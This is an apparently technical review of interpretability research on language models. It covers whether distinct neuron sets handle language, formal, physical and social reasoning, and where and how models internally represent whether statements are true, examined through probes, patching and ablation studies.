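Han and colleagues have the strongest evidence so far for specialised parts in language models. They studied six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They gave the models 46 tasks from four domains, which they chose because each corresponds to a separate network in the human brain:

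- Language (8 tasks), such as choosing "man" or "men" after "this" or "these".
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), covering arithmetic, logic and short pieces of Python code.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as whether an object dropped in water floats or sinks.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition.

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but need different answers. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs where it answered both prompts correctly, and left out any task where it did so for fewer than 60% of pairs. For each remaining task, they added up each neuron's scores and selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest totals, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

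They then measured how much the sets for different tasks overlap, using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of members two sets share divided by the number that belong to at least one. If two tasks have 1,000 neurons each and share 229, the two sets together contain 1,771 different neurons, and the overlap is 229/1,771, or 12.9%. If they share only 58, the overlap is 58/1,942, or 3.0%.

Han and colleagues found those averages within and across domains. The percentages are raw overlaps, which the researchers rescaled for a diagram but not for any of the statistics.

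Even two tasks from the same domain have mostly different top neurons. Two random sets of 1,000 neurons from a million would share about one, and tasks from different domains share nearly sixty times as many. The domains are distinct but overlap substantially.

An algorithm that grouped tasks only by their overlap nearly recovered the four domains. Its grouping scored 0.78 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

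To test whether the neurons matter, Han and colleagues interfered with the top neurons for one task while the model did another. For example, they could run the model on a coding problem but give the addition neurons the values they would have had on the altered version of that problem. If the model uses those neurons for code, its answer should shift towards the wrong one. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks.

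| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
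| All tasks | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

Disabling each domain's neurons reduced performance more in that domain than in the others, but the difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

The overall loss of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points. Some of the formal tasks are also near-duplicates. Eight of them are four kinds of calculation, each written once in symbols and once in words, so it is not surprising that a model reuses neurons between "132 − 129 =" and a similar sum spelled out. But arithmetic also shares more neurons with coding than with physical reasoning, which is harder to explain by near-duplicate tasks.

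The size of the losses also depends on what replaces the neurons' activations. Values from an altered prompt remove information and also push the model towards a particular wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models, these values reduced performance within formal reasoning by 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 points when the activations were replaced with their averages and 6.2 when they were set to zero. For social reasoning, the three losses were 5.6, 1.9 and 1.5 points. The neurons still affected their own domain more than others under all three methods, but most of the model's performance didn't depend on them.

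The specialised neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle-to-late layers, though language neurons are also common in early ones. The study therefore supports the phrase "distinct regions" only in the weaker sense of distinct sets of neurons scattered through the same layers, not in the sense of separate stretches of the network.

Han and colleagues also give an example of a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms one ability but not another, and removing a second part does the reverse. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car differs from one kept at room temperature. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right when they set its top language neurons to zero. When they instead set its top physical-reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote good English but drew the wrong conclusions. For this example, they removed the top 5% of neurons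 instead of 0.1% so that the damage would be visible in a single answer.

### Could the prompts explain the grouping?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Social tasks mention people and feelings, and physical tasks mention objects and materials, so the neurons might respond to the subject of a prompt and have little to do with reasoning.

One check used GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, which can represent such words but cannot do most of the tasks. It got both versions right in 77% of language pairs but only 3% to 9% of reasoning pairs. Guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs. GPT-2 did worse than that on reasoning because it tended to prefer the same answer for both versions.

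Its overlap within domains was still 2.7 times its overlap across them. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6, at the edge of statistical significance. With all tasks included, the ratio in the six large models ranged from 3.5 to 5.9.

This suggests that the separation between kinds of reasoning depends at least partly on being able to reason. But GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than most of the other models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning ability. Han and colleagues describe the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but the standardised effect was 0.37 in GPT-2 and the lowest value among the others was 0.68, about twice as large.

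The second check measured the similarity of the prompts directly. Han and colleagues compared tasks using word counts, two kinds of word vectors and a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, then grouped the tasks by each measure. None of these groupings matched the four domains nearly as well as the grouping by neuron overlap, which had an index of 0.78. The sentence model came closest, with an index of 0.39.

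They also ran a regression to see whether belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It did for all four similarity measures, but the coefficient was only 0.14 with the sentence model, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the others. So the meaning of the prompts probably explains much of the grouping, but not all.

The form of the answers may also explain part of the result. Han and colleagues computed the scores at the last token before the answer, where a neuron can score highly by favouring a particular type of word, such as numbers in arithmetic tasks. Controlling for similar prompts does not fully control for similar answers, and experiments on judging true and false have the same problem.

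### Circuits for formal and functional language tasks

Hanna and colleagues reach a more sceptical conclusion with a related method. They distinguish formal tasks, which involve getting the form of language right, from functional tasks, which require reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of a situation. The view they test holds that one language network in the human brain handles the formal tasks and is separate from the systems that handle the functional ones.

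They looked for a circuit for each task, meaning a small set of parts and connections that accounts for most of the model's behaviour. To test a circuit, they run the model on a prompt while every connection outside the circuit carries values from an altered prompt. They then measure the faithfulness F:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the model's normal performance, m_∅ its performance on the altered prompt and m_C its performance when only the circuit has the right values. Suppose the model normally favours the right verb by 0.8, the altered prompt gives −0.6, and the circuit gives 0.6. Then F is 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit with an F of at least 0.85.

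An ablated part may be necessary for the task but far from sufficient to perform it. A faithful circuit contains nearly everything that distinguishes one answer from the other.

In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the circuits for two different formal tasks had a median Jaccard overlap of 0.15. The median was 0.11 between a formal and a functional task, the same as between two functional tasks. Clustering the tasks by overlap did not separate them into formal and functional groups. Circuits for closely similar tasks overlapped more. Naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to had an overlap of 0.43, and three tasks about tracking people or objects in a short description averaged 0.27.

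Every circuit included every feed-forward block in the model. Hanna and colleagues call these shared connections an "MLP backbone" that runs through all the layers. Excluding the backbone from the comparison cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, so the circuits also shared some connections outside it.

Hanna and colleagues got a different result when they ran the circuit for one task on another task instead of counting shared connections. Formal circuits restored a median of 11% of performance on other formal tasks, and functional circuits restored a median of 14% on other functional tasks. When circuits of one type were run on tasks of the other type, the medians were 1% and 5%.

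These are small amounts, but clustering by this measure separated the formal tasks from the functional ones. The separation was clearer when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole heads and feed-forward blocks, or with individual neurons. Two circuits can share few connections and still have the most important ones in common. They therefore find some separation between formal and functional tasks, but no single region for formal language.

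### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they selected different things:

| Study | Units | Reason for selection | Share selected | Model size (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Numbers in the residual stream | Respond more to one set of inputs | 1% | Up to 13 |
| Jamaa and colleagues | Numbers in the residual stream | Respond more to one set of inputs | 1% | 3 to 90 |
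| Hanna and colleagues | Connections between components | Affect the answer | About 0.7% to 3% | 2 to 8 |
| Han and colleagues | MLP neurons | Affect the answer | 0.1% | 24 to 123 |

The measured specialisation depends heavily on the share of neurons selected. When Han and colleagues widened their selection from 0.1% to 5% of neurons, overlap across domains rose from 3.0% to 10.2%, while overlap within domains rose only from 12.9% to 14.1%. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap therefore fell from 4.3 to 1.4. Part of that fall is a mathematical effect of comparing larger sets, but the most influential neurons also seem to be the most specialised.

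Hanna and colleagues needed larger selections because they wanted the selected parts to be able to perform the task. Their neuron circuits were nearly as large as those built from whole components, which took up about a quarter of the model. In their main analysis, the overlap among formal tasks was again about 1.4 times the overlap between formal and functional tasks. The units differ too much for a direct comparison, but both results fit a model with a few specialised neurons and many shared parts.

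The choice of tasks also affects how much overlap a study finds within a domain, because close variants will overlap more than tasks with less in common. Three of the eight language tasks in the 46-task study test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these", whereas Hanna and colleagues chose five formal tasks that are less alike.

Model size cannot explain why the reasoning localisers failed, since four of the six models in the 46-task study are also among the eleven language models that Jamaa and colleagues tested. The method of choosing units is a likelier explanation. A unit can respond strongly to hard arithmetic without affecting the answer. The localiser studies also averaged activations over all the tokens in each problem or story, so the ranking of units could reflect differences in wording that had little to do with solving it.

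The choice of unit and ablation method also helps to explain the conflicting results on language. Removing the language units identified by AlKhamissi and colleagues left models unable to produce a sensible sentence, whereas interfering with the language neurons identified by Han and colleagues lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point. The first procedure zeroes parts of the residual stream, which every later layer takes as input. The second finds neurons that favour one grammatical form over another just before the answer, and a model can solve an equation without those neurons.

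A better localiser may also find parts that earlier ones missed. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use the same parts for theory of mind and for pragmatics (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words). They used four theory-of-mind localisers instead of one, with 100 newly generated stories per condition instead of ten, and recorded activations at the last token before the answer. Unlike AlKhamissi and colleagues, they report causal evidence that theory-of-mind units can be localised, and "suggestive evidence" that the two abilities share mechanisms.

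Their behavioural results also suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics share parts. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two abilities correlated at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did, after accounting for a model's size and type. Correlated scores do not prove that two abilities share parts, since better training could improve both.

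Shared parts for these two abilities are consistent with the 46-task study, because both would fall within its social domain. But they show that a model may not have separate parts for two skills that psychologists name separately.

### What the 46 tasks leave out

None of the four domains is factual truth judgement, and none of the 46 tasks requires the model to judge whether a statement about the world is true. A few tasks come close. In one logic task, the model answers "yes" or "no" to whether a conclusion follows from two premises. Another gives two conclusions and the question "Which is right?" or "Which is wrong?". In a social task, the model must decide whether Ali believes or doubts that a candle is in the bakery.

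In each case, the prompt contains the facts that decide the answer, so the model does not have to recall anything and check it against a claim. Continuing "sapphires, and other" with "gems" does require knowledge, but the model does not have to judge whether a claim is true.

The four domains also came from brain research, which had already identified a network for each. Research on the prefrontal cortex has not established a comparable network for truth, so truth is not an obvious fifth domain.

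Researchers could still add truth judgements to the set of tasks and see which neurons they use. They would need to ask the model whether statements about several subjects, such as sums, everyday physics and people's feelings, are true. If the model has a general system for judging truth, these tasks should share more neurons with each other than with ordinary tasks on the same subjects, even when the answers use different words. If judging "37 + 15 = 52" mostly uses the neurons for arithmetic, and judging whether losing a competition makes Ali sad mostly uses those for social reasoning, the model has specialised parts but no separate one for truth.

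## Finding where true and false statements become distinguishable

Many experiments give models true and false claims about the world, but most are designed only to detect a truth signal, not to identify which parts of the model produce it. Finding where the signal appears still narrows the search for those parts, because any part that compares statements with facts must act at or before that point.

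### Training a probe on matched statements

The first step is to write true and false statements that are otherwise as similar as possible. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, wrote 6,084 of them on six topics. For five topics, they filled in sentences from tables. They used the row for hydrogen to write the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and took a number from another row to write the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth topic, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, then dropped 48 that at least one of two annotators questioned.

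The second step is to run a model on each statement and save its activations at a chosen layer and token, usually the last one in the statement. Azaria and Mitchell used OPT-6.7b and LLAMA2-7b, two older models from Meta with 32 layers each, and saved activations from five layers.

The third step is to train a probe on the saved vectors. A linear probe calculates the probability that a statement is true as follows:

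p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In this formula, h is the saved vector, w is the list of weights, w · h is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into p, the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss, which is −log p for each true statement and −log(1 − p) for each false one.

In the earlier example with two numbers, the true statements gave (3, 1) and (1, 3) and the false ones gave (2, 0) and (0, 2). The weights w, here (1, 1), are the truth direction. With b = −3, both true statements get a total of 1 and a probability of 0.73, while both false ones get −1 and 0.27, so a cut-off of 0.5 classifies all four correctly.

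Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers. Such a network can learn to separate true from false statements even when no straight boundary could, so its success does not show that the language model represents truth along a single direction.

The last step is to test the probe on a topic that was not in its training data, since a probe trained and tested on cities could do well by learning something specific to cities. Azaria and Mitchell held out each of six topics in turn and trained on the other five. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLAMA2-7b, where guessing would give about 50%. In LLAMA2-7b, accuracy ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements.

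The same classifier reached only 54% accuracy with vectors from BERT. It was not just memorising the sentences, because when Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels "true" and "false", it could fit only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% for the real labels.

Accuracy was lower on statements that OPT-6.7b had generated. On 245 of these, the classifier was right between 56% and 64% of the time, depending on the layer, and it labelled about 70% of them true although only about half were. Raising the cut-off for labelling a statement true improved the best result to 71%. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the classifier labelled any plausible statement true. Their training data could have encouraged this, because its false statements were made with values from random rows and were often absurd.

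Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the test with harder material. They sampled plausible false statements from tables and built sets of true and false statements, tailored to each model, from question-answering data. In two open models, they only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and probes still generalised poorly to model-generated statements. If a truth signal weakens when the false statements become plausible, it probably reflected plausibility at least partly.

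### Shifting the signal to change the answer

Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment showed that activations at the end of a statement affect the model's later verdict. These activations were in layers 7 to 13 of LLaMA-13B and layers 8 to 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. True and false statements separated in somewhat later layers when they joined two claims with "and". Marks and Tegmark therefore trained their probes on activations at the full stop, in the last layer of each range.

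They compared the standard linear probe with a simpler one, which they call a mass-mean probe. Its weights are the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones:

w = μ_true − μ_false

Standard training tilts the classifier's weights to avoid interference from other features, such as sentence topic. This helps with classification, but the weights may no longer point in the direction along which the truth signal varies.

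To find out whether the model uses the direction, they added w to the activations at the end of false statements, such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'", and subtracted it at the end of true ones. They scaled w so that, for the probe, the shift turned an average false statement into an average true one. The model then had to label the statement TRUE or FALSE. For false statements, they measured the effect as:

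effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus the average probability of "FALSE". Suppose D is normally 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the shift raises it to 0.4 for the false ones. The shift has raised D by 0.8 out of a gap of 1.0, so the effect is 0.8. An effect of 1 means the model accepts shifted false statements as confidently as real true ones. The measure for true statements works the same way in reverse.

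| Source of the direction in LLaMA-13B | Probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Statements about cities and their negations | Standard | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Standard | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The strongest shift moved the average answer from "TRUE" with 77% probability to "FALSE" with 92% probability. A direction learned from statements about cities changed the model's answers about Spanish words, which is good evidence that the model uses something along that direction.

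It is less clear that this something is truth. The last two rows use directions learned from nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. Marks and Tegmark describe the effect of these directions as much smaller, and conclude that the model represents more than how probable a text is. The effect is much smaller with the standard probe, but the mass-mean direction for likely text had almost two-thirds of the effect of the best truth direction on false statements, and four-fifths in LLaMA-2-13B (0.68 compared with 0.85). Much of what the shift changes may therefore be the model's representation of how probable the text is.

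### Attention heads with a readable signal

Researchers can narrow the search from the residual stream to specific components by training a separate probe on the output of each attention head. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They ranked the heads by probe accuracy, then shifted the outputs of a small number of top-ranked heads to make the model's answers more truthful.

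In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to test whether models inherit such heads. They gave each model a passage or an image, a question about it, and either a truthful or a made-up answer. They then trained a probe on each head's output at the end of the answer to distinguish truthful answers from made-up ones. A head's "Truth Score" is its probe's accuracy on held-out examples.

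Vicuna-7B is a chat model, and LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT are versions of it that also accept images. In this family and another based on Qwen2.5, the scores of corresponding heads correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98. When Choi and colleagues used different data for the text model and the image models, the correlation in the Vicuna family was still 0.51 to 0.64. The correlation between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, an unrelated model, was 0.04 to 0.08. Further training hardly changed the attention heads' weights within the Vicuna family, which probably explains why their scores stayed similar.

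The low correlation with Mistral-7B is evidence against a fixed location for these heads across models. If the best heads were concentrated at the same depth in both models, the scores would correlate to some extent. The two models could still have equivalent heads in different positions, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary and the fifth head in one model need not match the fifth head in another.

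Choi and colleagues also report that 80% of the top 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5 are in layers 10 to 31, and associate them with reasoning about the context. But this range covers 22 of the model's 32 layers, so about 69% of randomly chosen heads would also fall within it.

They then multiplied each head's output by a factor that rose with its score. This reduced made-up answers on several benchmarks, so the heads have some influence on the output. But the scores measure whether an answer fits the given passage or image, and an answer can fit a false passage. A high-scoring head also may not make the comparison itself, since heads move information between tokens and might only pass on a signal from an earlier layer.

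### Two sources for one signal

A probe's accuracy does not show where its signal comes from, and the source can differ between answers. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this using answers that the models wrote themselves. For example, a model might be asked "What is the capital of South Carolina?" and reply "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education". A probe on the activations at the answer predicts whether the answer is wrong.

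Luo and colleagues used attention knockout to test whether the probe's prediction depends on the question. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and gathers information from them in proportion to these weights. The researchers set the weights on the key words of the question, here "capital" and "South Carolina", to zero for all later tokens. They did this in every layer up to the one where the probe takes its input, so that nothing from these words could reach the answer. Then they ran the probe again.

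If the prediction flipped, they called the case Q-Anchored, because the signal depended on the question. If it stayed the same, they called it A-Anchored, because the signal seemed to come from the answer. They found both kinds in 12 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Blocking random words of the question had almost no effect.

Part of this result follows from the sorting, since cases where the prediction flips will show larger probability changes. Luo and colleagues therefore added two checks. They replaced the question's subject with one from another question, which made a correct answer wrong, and the probe's prediction flipped significantly more often in the Q-Anchored cases. They also ran the model on the answer alone, and the probe's predictions for A-Anchored cases hardly changed.

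These checks also interfere with the question, so they are not fully independent of the first test. But before the sorting, Luo and colleagues measured how strongly attention from the question to the answer affected the probe. The values formed two peaks, one near zero, which supports a real division into two groups.

Models answered Q-Anchored questions correctly more often, and those questions tended to be about better-known people and things. Luo and colleagues suggest that the signal depends on the question when the model has the relevant knowledge, and on patterns in the answer when it doesn't.

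The Q-Anchored signal is what one would expect if the model compared its answer with a recalled fact. The A-Anchored signal cannot come from comparing the answer with the question. It might reflect the answer's wording, or further claims in the answer that the model could check without seeing the question, such as the claim that Columbia houses the South Carolina State House. A single probe can therefore be accurate by combining signals that the model computes in different ways.

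### How a truth signal can arise without a truth system

Tracking truth helped Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model predict the next word. They propose that it also helps models trained on ordinary text, because statements tend to appear near others that share their truth value. For example, the claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after a sentence that calls the moon landing a hoax, so a model that registers that sentence as false can better predict the claim.

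The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled whether events happened. They labelled about 2.1% of the events "certainly false". Two events from the same article both had this label in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This support is weaker than it seems, because such labels mark events that the text presents as not having happened. If an article accurately reported that a strike did not take place, the strike would be labelled false.

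The toy model makes the benefit precise. In its training sequences, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo", both attributes are correct with probability ρ and otherwise random. If there are very many possible attributes, a model that knows which case it is in reduces its average prediction loss on the second attribute by:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

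An example shows how the cancellation works. When the model has seen "France, Paris, Japan" and has to predict the next word, the following happens:

1. "France" adds its expected attribute, Paris, to the vector and subtracts itself.
2. The stated attribute "Paris" subtracts itself and adds the subject it belongs to, France. All four terms cancel.
3. "Japan" adds its own expected attribute, Tokyo, so the vector consists of Tokyo alone.
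4. Normalisation, which here sets the length to 1, leaves the vector as it is.

With "France, Rome, Japan", the terms do not cancel. The vector contains +Paris, −France, −Rome and +Italy as well as +Tokyo. If each term has size 1 and points in its own direction, the length is √5, or about 2.24, and normalisation divides every term by that number. Tokyo shrinks from 1 to 0.45. (The example leaves out the terms for word position and for Japan itself.)

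This lowers the model's confidence in Tokyo to the same level as its confidence in Paris. That is correct because the second attribute is random when the first pair is false.

A truth direction appears as a by-product. The terms for all attributes sum to 1 after the true pair. After the false pair, the terms for Tokyo, Paris and Rome sum to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 before normalisation and 0.45 after it. A probe that computes this sum can therefore separate true from false only after normalisation. For this model, a "true" attribute is the one that usually follows the subject in the training data.

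Ravfogel and colleagues then trained models that learned their word vectors and attention, rather than having them fixed. When 99% of the training sequences were true, a model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident after false statements. The signal also emerged when 99.9% of sequences were true, but not when all of them were. Small transformers with feed-forward blocks, trained on sentences about real facts, also memorised the facts before the truth signal appeared, though each was trained on only one kind of fact.

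In Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, the correct final word of a statement was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations at layer 11 from the false average towards the true average tended to make the correct word more likely, even after false sentences. Both results fit the hypothesis about why models track truth. They do not show that Llama-3-8B computes the signal by cancellation, and Ravfogel and colleagues say their mechanism is probably not the only one.

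### When a model does not use a readable signal

A probe can often separate true statements from false ones much better than the model does when asked. In Azaria and Mitchell's experiment, OPT-6.7b labelled about 54% of statements correctly after seeing a few labelled examples, while the probe reached 71%.

Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-3-8B. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On four sets of questions, an ordinary probe reached 70% to 89%, while the probability the model gave to its own answer being true reached only 50% to 56%. This was a base model, not trained to follow instructions, so it may have responded poorly when asked to judge its answers. Even so, information that a probe could read had little influence on the model's verdicts.

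In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) planted falsehoods about 25 facts in prompts to Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text. When they built the falsehood into a question as an assumption, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model went along with it for 18 of the 25 facts. When they stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, the model went along with it for between one and four of them.

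Across all versions, the model made 29 errors. In 25 of these, the correct word was still among the ten highest-ranked words in an intermediate layer. Davide and Collovà established this with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates a vector in the residual stream into scores for words. The method also gives each word a direction, v, which they could remove from the stream:

new h = h − (h · v)v

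For example, removing the component of h = (3, 1) along v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). The researchers removed one direction at a time, at every token and in layers 19 to 29, and reran the 25 prompts.

| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| Word for the planted falsehood | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Linear probe for false premises | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Word for the true answer | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
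| Unrelated word | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Random direction | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |

The probe, trained on 640 prompts about other facts, distinguished false premises from true ones with 77% accuracy at its best layer. Davide and Collovà conclude that a signal can be easy to detect without controlling the model's output.

Twenty-five prompts to a single model are a very small sample, and 18 of them use the same kind of framing. The intervention that corrected 11 answers also made three worse, and the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 27% to 63%. Removing the probe's direction corrected no answers, but even if its true correction rate were 10%, a sample of 25 would contain no corrections about 7% of the time.

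The choice of layers also made a null result more likely. The probe was most accurate at layer 10, but Davide and Collovà removed its direction in layers 19 to 29, where a probe was only about 61% accurate. Other parts of the model could already have used the signal before layer 19.

More importantly, a model that used a signal for false premises would presumably use it to reject them. Removing the signal should then cause new errors, and there is little reason to expect it to correct old ones. The model had already got all 25 prompts wrong, so the experiment could hardly have detected this. A better test would remove the probe's direction from layer 10 onwards on the 96 prompts where the model had rejected the false premise, and count how often the model then accepted it.

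## Testing whether one truth signal serves every kind of statement

Researchers train most truth probes on simple facts, such as which country a city is in. If a model has one system for judging truth, its truth signal should be much the same for statements that involve negation, counting or addition as for these simple facts. They test this in two ways.

One test is to train a probe on one task and apply it to another. The usual score is again the AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe that scores near 0 still separates true statements from false ones but labels them the wrong way round.

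The other way is to measure the angle between the truth directions of two tasks. Researchers usually report its cosine:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · w_B) / (|w_A| |w_B|)

Here w_A and w_B are the probe weights for tasks A and B, and |w| is the length of w. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For example, (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 45 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.71. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers almost always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05, so even 0.3 is far more than expected by chance.

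### Facts, counts and sums

Poulis and colleagues ran both tests on nine tasks in four small chat models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemma family. All the examples in this table are true:

| Task | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany (shortened) |
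| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund (shortened) |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | As F4, but with 2 in Germany and 1 in Greece |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

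In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for F0 to F3 became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. The signals for sums, F4 and F5 emerged much later. F3 behaved like the simple facts, probably because a model can check each of two cities without counting. With three cities, the AUC fell from about 1.0 to close to the 0.8 of the five-city task, so the need to count seems to matter more than the length of the list.

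These depths matter for the claim about distinct regions because a transformer runs its layers once, in order. If the truth of a simple fact is readable by layer 5, the components that make it readable run before the model computes a sum in, say, layer 15, so they cannot also check that sum. A single system that judged both the fact and the sum would have to come after the layer that computes the sum.

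### Negation

In early layers, the signal for facts does not track truth in general. F0 probes were nearly perfect on their own task from layer 4, but their AUC on negated facts was near 0 in layers 4 to 10. For example, they labelled the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain such failures with two directions. A general direction, t_G, points from false to true for all statements. A polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones. The signs in this table show which side of each direction a statement falls on:

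| Statement | True? | Do city and country belong together? | t_G | t_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | − | − |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | − | + |

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each direction explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, both explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling. The two-direction pattern therefore looks like a stage in the model's processing.

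In the table, the signs for t_P match the column on whether the city and country belong together, so an early probe probably detects that association before the model has applied the "not". Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. But every F0 statement is affirmative, so polarity alone could not separate the true ones from the false ones. The later signal depends on what the whole sentence claims, which is much closer to what a truth system would need.

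### Transfer between tasks

At layer 25, F0 probes worked well on negated facts and pairs of facts but poorly on F4 and F5. A probe trained on single-operation sums had an average AUC of 0.96 on F0 to F2. Sums and sentences about cities share neither subject nor wording, so this result is good evidence of a signal that is not specific to one task. But a probe trained on two-operation sums transferred only weakly to the same facts.

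Other results suggest that one truth signal does not serve every kind of statement. The single-operation probe did much worse on sums with two operations and worse still on sums with three. A probe trained on F3 reached only 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for one trained on F4.

Some of these failures may have little to do with truth, because the models may have been unable to do the harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues did not check this, and a model that cannot work out a sum has no correct result to compare with the stated one. Inability does not explain the gap between 0.57 and 0.82, however, since something in the F4 activations clearly correlates with the right answer. The F4 probe may have found a separate truth signal or learned a clue specific to counting.

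### What a request to judge changes

The nearly perpendicular truth directions for bare and judged facts could mean that judging involves something that reading does not. The control prompts in the same study suggest a less dramatic explanation:

| Before the statement | After the statement | Truth direction compared with the bare statement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the following correct? | Nothing | Closely aligned |
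| Green table running bright. | Answer: | Low similarity in most layers |
| Read the following sentence. | Answer: | Low similarity in most layers |
| Is the following correct? | Answer: | Lower still, nearly perpendicular for simple facts |

The request alone hardly changed the direction at the end of the statement. Most of the change came with the word "Answer", even after a meaningless prefix. At that point the model is about to produce a reply, so the probe may partly detect which answer word comes next.

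The request to judge improved transfer, but the meaningless prefix and the request to read did not. With the request to judge, the average AUC of single-operation probes on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and two-operation probes, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96. In the Gemma models, the gain appeared mainly when probes trained on counting were applied to simple facts. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor in all four models.

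Asking a model for a verdict seems to align some of its truth signals with each other. A shared judging mechanism would produce this alignment, but so would a shared answer word. Poulis and colleagues also compared each control prompt with the bare statement, but did not compare the request to read with the request to judge. Their cosines therefore do not measure how far judging differs from reading when both prompts end in "Answer", because two directions can both be perpendicular to a third and still be identical.

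### When perpendicular directions mislead

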